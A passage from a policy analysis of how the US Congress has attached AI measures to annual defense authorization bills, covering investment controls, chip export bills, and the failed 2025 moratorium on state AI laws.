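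The Treasury proposed rules under the Act on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The rules from Biden's order remain in force until the Treasury finishes the new ones. Investors had sent about 100 notifications under the existing rules in 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Those rules ban investment in Chinese AI developers only when their systems pass certain computing-power thresholds or have certain uses. The proposal would ban investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, and would add biotechnology, which the statute does not name, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many purely financial ones, such as stock purchases, according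 to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

The COINS Act, like the export and investment statutes in the FY2019 act, binds private companies but does not displace any state law. Most of it wrote an existing federal program into law.

### What negotiators left out

In December 2022, Democrats tried to add the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act to the FY2023 defense bill. The act would have let news publishers bargain collectively with large online platforms over payment for their articles. Meta threatened to remove news from its platforms if the act passed. Civil liberties groups that often criticize Meta also opposed the act because they feared it would deter platforms from moderating misleading content.

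The Rural Blog's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act won't be in must-pass defense bill* (2022) quotes a Bloomberg Government story that gives two reasons for dropping it. Members of both parties had concerns about the bill itself, and Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, objected to adding unrelated items to the defense bill. Danielle Coffey of the News Media Alliance, a publishers' group that supported the measure, gave Fung only the second reason in *Meta avoids showdown over news content in US after journalism bargaining bill*. That reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the same NDAA included the Advancing American AI Act, which was no more about defense but put duties on agencies instead of companies.

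Civilian AI bills also failed at the end of 2024, even though most resembled the National AI Initiative Act. One would have authorized the AI Safety Institute at NIST, and another the National AI Research Resource. Axios (2024) attributes their failure to a few Senate Republicans, above all Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation, although they had industry support and sponsors in both parties. He was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and about to become its chair, so one of the four corners was openly opposed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans more generally, saying they had walked away from the talks after winning the November election.

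The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Banks, came closer to becoming law. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its FY2026 bill, but the House did not. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy many of these chips, supported it. Nvidia, which designs most of them, opposed it and said it would not leave American customers short even without the law.

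The White House sided with Nvidia. In September 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, which the administration thought would undermine its plan to sell American chips around the world, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By early December the measure had been left out of the defense bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes this as a victory for Nvidia's lobbying.

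The investment controls are a useful comparison with the GAIN AI Act because both went through the same negotiation. Both measures were in the Senate bill only, had supporters in both parties, and restricted American business with China. Before the text came out, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the investment controls were likely to survive and the GAIN AI Act was not. The clearest difference was that the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, while Cornyn presented the investment controls as part of the administration's own policy. Nvidia also opposed the act, so the comparison does not separate the president's influence from the company's.

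### AI laws outside the defense bill

Kraus's assessment of the NDAA is right if measured by the number of provisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the AI Training Act and the CHIPS Act among the laws that set AI requirements for federal agencies, but Congress passed both in the months before ChatGPT's release, slightly too early to count against the assessment. The July 2025 tax and spending law, however, included money for AI work at the Defense and Energy departments, which an NDAA could not have provided.

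The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the strongest counterexample. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It binds private companies and individuals nationwide and probably affects more people than all of the Pentagon's AI pilot programs together, a difference that doesn't show up in a count that weights every provision equally.

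Kraus's statement also concerns only the bills that succeeded, so it does not show how often AI bills survive once their sponsors try to attach them to the NDAA. Many did not between 2022 and 2025. A standalone bill is sometimes quicker than the NDAA. The stopgap bill that collapsed in December 2024 had contained both the investment controls and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as Axios (2024) reported. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act separately, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The investment controls became law seven months later, in the next NDAA.

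## Late 2025 and after: how both sides used the precedents

### From the budget bill to the defense bill

The proposal to block state AI laws first moved through Congress in the tax and spending bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The House passed that bill in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium. Senators later cut the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted certain federal broadband money. They tied it to that money because a budget bill may contain only measures on spending and revenue, as *Scalise* (Neenan, 2025) explains.

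On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, also voted to remove it, so the count overstates how many senators disliked the idea. But the measure had still failed in a bill that needed only a simple majority.

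On 17 November Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said House leaders were "looking at" putting the moratorium in the NDAA (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Trump backed him on social media the next evening, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led the lobbying.

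On 2 December Scalise gave up on putting the moratorium in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that supporters were "still looking at other places", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Daily Signal reports that Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, had heard that the proposal had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. The negotiators published their text without the moratorium less than a week after Scalise's concession. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, the kind of step that Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had predicted.

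### Who cited earlier defense bills

The National AI Initiative Act was the obvious precedent for putting civilian AI policy in an NDAA. Trump did not cite it in his post, nor did Scalise or Rogers in their reported remarks. It was also not cited by the opponents who wrote to Congress, including two Democratic senators, about 80 House Democrats, California's attorney general and a coalition of more than 200 organizations. None of these supporters or opponents named any other earlier NDAA.

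They and the reporters covering them made a general observation about the NDAA. Lima-Strong described it as a bill "often used to attach other policy measures", and the Washington Examiner and Quinlan made similar remarks. Quinlan came closest to giving an example, linking to an older story about an NDAA, the National Guard and state cybersecurity coordinators.

Rogers did appeal to precedent when he said that the NDAA "historically" includes outside measures if the responsible committees agree. But he didn't name a bill, and he was arguing against the addition.

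Opponents preferred to cite the 99 to 1 vote as a precedent. Markey and Warren (2025) did so in their letter to fellow Democratic senators, as did the House Democrats in a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) and the coalition in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The House Democrats' warning of a "dangerous precedent" referred to the executive order that Trump was then considering.

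Specific defense bills came up later, when Basumallik and colleagues cited the Nunn-Lugar program and the Huawei restrictions in July 2026 to show that the NDAA can achieve broad policy goals. They were writing about how the government should govern its own AI, not about state law. The history of AI riders therefore played little part in the dispute over state laws, and both sides argued from a loose impression of it.

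### The case for using the bill

Supporters' most practical argument was that no other bill was about to pass. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the NDAA "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). Bullock (2025), a critic of the moratorium, partly agrees in *AI Federalism*. He accepts that polarization may make it harder to pass narrow preemption laws one at a time, as Congress did in the twentieth century, and that early state rules can become entrenched before anyone knows whether they are sensible.

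But a shortage of other bills explains only why sponsors wanted a place in the NDAA, not why the armed services leaders would give them one. A separate bill was also possible, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law on its own that May. Either bill would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so using the NDAA could save the sponsors time, but they would still have to negotiate with Democrats.

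The appeal to established practice is a strong response to the objection that AI preemption is irrelevant to a defense bill. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan there was "really no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". The consumer group Public Citizen called the bill "wholly distinct from tech regulation" in *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*. But earlier NDAAs included export, investment and company-ownership laws, so it is hard to argue that only defense measures belong there.

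However, the way those measures got into the bill is also part of the precedent. Leaders of the responsible House committee wrote the AI initiative together, and it was in the House bill before negotiations began. Controls on investment in China failed twice while a committee chair or a party leader opposed them. Anyone who relies on the custom of adding riders also has to account for the fact that Congress usually leaves out the ones that powerful members oppose.

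Supporters also had a security argument. Trump wrote that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group tied to a pro-AI political fund, told Semafor that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would burden startups and hand leadership to China. His figure includes bills as well as enacted laws, and most state bills fail. Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers.

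The argument is strongest for rules on the most advanced models, which Bullock thinks the federal government should mostly regulate in any case. It is much weaker for a law like Tennessee's, which protects singers from having their voices imitated. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican on the Commerce Committee, defended that law to Semafor and called a moratorium a mistake. Competition with China could justify a narrow clause on frontier models in a defense bill, but a ban on nearly all state AI laws needs another justification.

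### The case against

Almost nobody had access to the proposal's text. In November, MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that leaders had published neither the text nor a summary. Neenan still found the wording unclear after Scalise had given up.

Critics mostly assumed the provision would repeat the summer's moratorium, but they may have been wrong. Insurance Journal reported that some drafts in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". Negotiators often settle a provision's wording late, but the lack of a text mattered more than usual here because the summer's fight had been about details such as how long the ban would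 last and which laws it would spare.

MacKenzie's other procedural point was that neither chamber had passed a defense bill containing preemption. Joe Courtney had objected to the Section 230 repeal in 2020 on the same ground. Leaders do add new text to informally negotiated bills, and no rule stops them. But the two most substantial civilian AI measures with a contested history to be enacted through the defense bill, the AI initiative and the investment controls, had each been in one chamber's bill first.

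The lack of committee agreement was a bigger obstacle than Rogers's objection alone suggests. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was the second of the four lead negotiators to oppose the measure in public. He called it a giveaway to Big Tech, the Washington Examiner reported. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill" and promised, "we will block it."

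It is fair to ask why a handful of committee leaders should be able to block what the president and the House leadership want, but House and Senate leaders could have overruled them and chose not to.

A deeper objection was that the measure would have taken powers away from states, whereas earlier AI riders created programs or federal duties. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued in a 2025 letter that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The House Democrats stressed that Congress was offering no protections to replace those it would remove.

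Supporters can answer that Congress often overrides state law, and sometimes deliberately puts no federal rule in its place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did this for fares and routes. Bullock accepts the example but points out that it covered little, since states kept their laws on airport zoning, lost luggage and pilots' licenses. Federal law on medical devices displaces far more state regulation, but it comes with an elaborate federal approval system. He found no precedent for the summer's moratorium, which combined very broad scope with no federal rules.

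The House Democrats also accused supporters of "sidestepping public debate and bypassing the regular committee process". This complaint would apply to much of any NDAA. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, never had its own floor vote in either chamber. But the Senate had voted on the moratorium five months earlier and rejected it. If, as supporters could argue, a revised text deserved a fresh hearing, the natural course was a floor amendment with its own vote, which Lima-Strong mentioned as an option, rather than inclusion in a package that members had to accept or reject whole.

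Finally, the measure put the defense bill at risk. Markey and Warren asked Democratic senators to oppose any NDAA that contained the moratorium. This was a serious threat because the bill probably needed 60 votes, although nobody knows how many Democrats would have carried it out. The moratorium's supporters could reply that its opponents were creating the danger they warned about. Trump had also endangered the bill in 2020, when he threatened to veto it unless it repealed Section 230, and Congress overrode his veto.

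But in 2025 the threat helped those who wanted the measure left out. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the bill. Leaders determined to pass a bill have a strong reason to drop whatever endangers it.

A better-chosen bill probably would not have saved the moratorium. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it told Congress that its concerns were the same for a defense bill, a separate bill or an executive order. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the lack of a meaningful federal standard. The record fits that explanation better than Scalise's remark about the "best place", since the idea had now failed in two bills with different procedures and vote thresholds.

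### Whether an NDAA had overridden state law before

Earlier defense bills had displaced state law, but narrowly. The FY2007 act contained what is now called the Military Lending Act, which caps the annual cost of many loans to service members and their families at 36 percent. It binds private lenders and overrides conflicting state laws, including state limits on interest. But it exists to protect military households, and it is a floor in Bonta's terms because it leaves in place any state law that protects them further.

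The FY2019 act has a clause further from defense. Its export control statute restricts American companies' participation in boycotts that foreign countries organize against other countries, and it overrides state laws on the subject. This is a small exception, since the act's trade provisions otherwise left state law alone. Congress carried the clause over from an older export law, and detailed federal rules already covered the subject.

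Neither of these two clauses comes close to exempting a whole civilian technology from state regulation, though there may well be other narrow clauses in the more than sixty acts. A better parallel for the moratorium's supporters was the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Bullock mentions as a sensible case of deregulation. Congress passed it in 1998 as part of a huge spending bill, and it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress had therefore already used a rider to temporarily ban one kind of state policy toward a new technology, but the ban covered only taxes and the bill was not an NDAA.

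### What happened to foreign aid

Using the defense bill can also change who controls a policy, a drawback that hardly came up in 2025. This happened with foreign aid, Chuzi's main example, because armed services committee staff wrote the new powers for the Secretary of Defense. The FY2006 act let the Defense Department use its own budget to train and equip foreign forces, work that had mainly belonged to the State Department. Such provisions, repeated every year, moved authority from State to Defense.

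AI policy has not followed quite the same path, since the National AI Initiative Act and the Advancing American AI Act both gave their main tasks to civilian agencies. The House Science Committee wrote the first of these acts, and Chuzi's account suggests that the result depends on who drafts the text. Her evidence is a poor argument against the state moratorium, which would have given the Pentagon no new role. It is a better warning for people who want AI safety rules and see the NDAA as their best chance. The FY2026 act's standards for assessing AI models, for instance, apply only to models the Defense Department uses.

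### The FY2027 bill

Preemption returned in 2026 as a separate bill. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had signed the House Democrats' letter against the moratorium in the NDAA. Her position changed only somewhat, because the letter objected mainly to preemption without federal protections, and the draft was part of a federal framework. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Reports on the AI measures lawmakers sought to add to the FY2027 defense bill mention other proposals but not preemption.

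In March 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting limits on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance and considering the NDAA as a vehicle for them, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The Trump administration had just designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

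Senators also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schiff and Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, had introduced a separate bill on the subject in July. It would let developers share information and coordinate defenses against the theft of models, cyberattacks, AI-enabled weapons and loss of control over advanced systems, according to Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct would stay illegal.

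Google, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI support the bill. The last two had signed the coalition letter against preemption in the NDAA. Their support for the policy does not imply support for passing it as a rider.

The chip controls have advanced furthest. By mid-July lawmakers had moved to put three export measures in the bill, and Beijing had denounced them, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives their contents as of 4 December:

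- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing such equipment in China into a requirement for US permission.

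On 3 December Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three. This agreement comes much closer to meeting the four-corners convention than anything the moratorium's supporters managed. The measures had also been public for months. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, but Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected it within days.

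Warren had therefore gone from threatening to oppose the NDAA over one technology rider to supporting three others. The two positions are compatible because her 2025 letter mostly attacked the moratorium itself, though it also complained about a "last-minute provision".

Nvidia also seems to have changed its position. It lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and at a hearing on 3 December Banks accused its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of now claiming to support the legislation. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks brought up.

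Both sides have also demanded a defense bill without riders. In 2025, Bonta urged Congress to "focus on the national defense" and keep the AI industry's measure out. In November 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026) called for a "clean" bill to protect the American AI chip industry.
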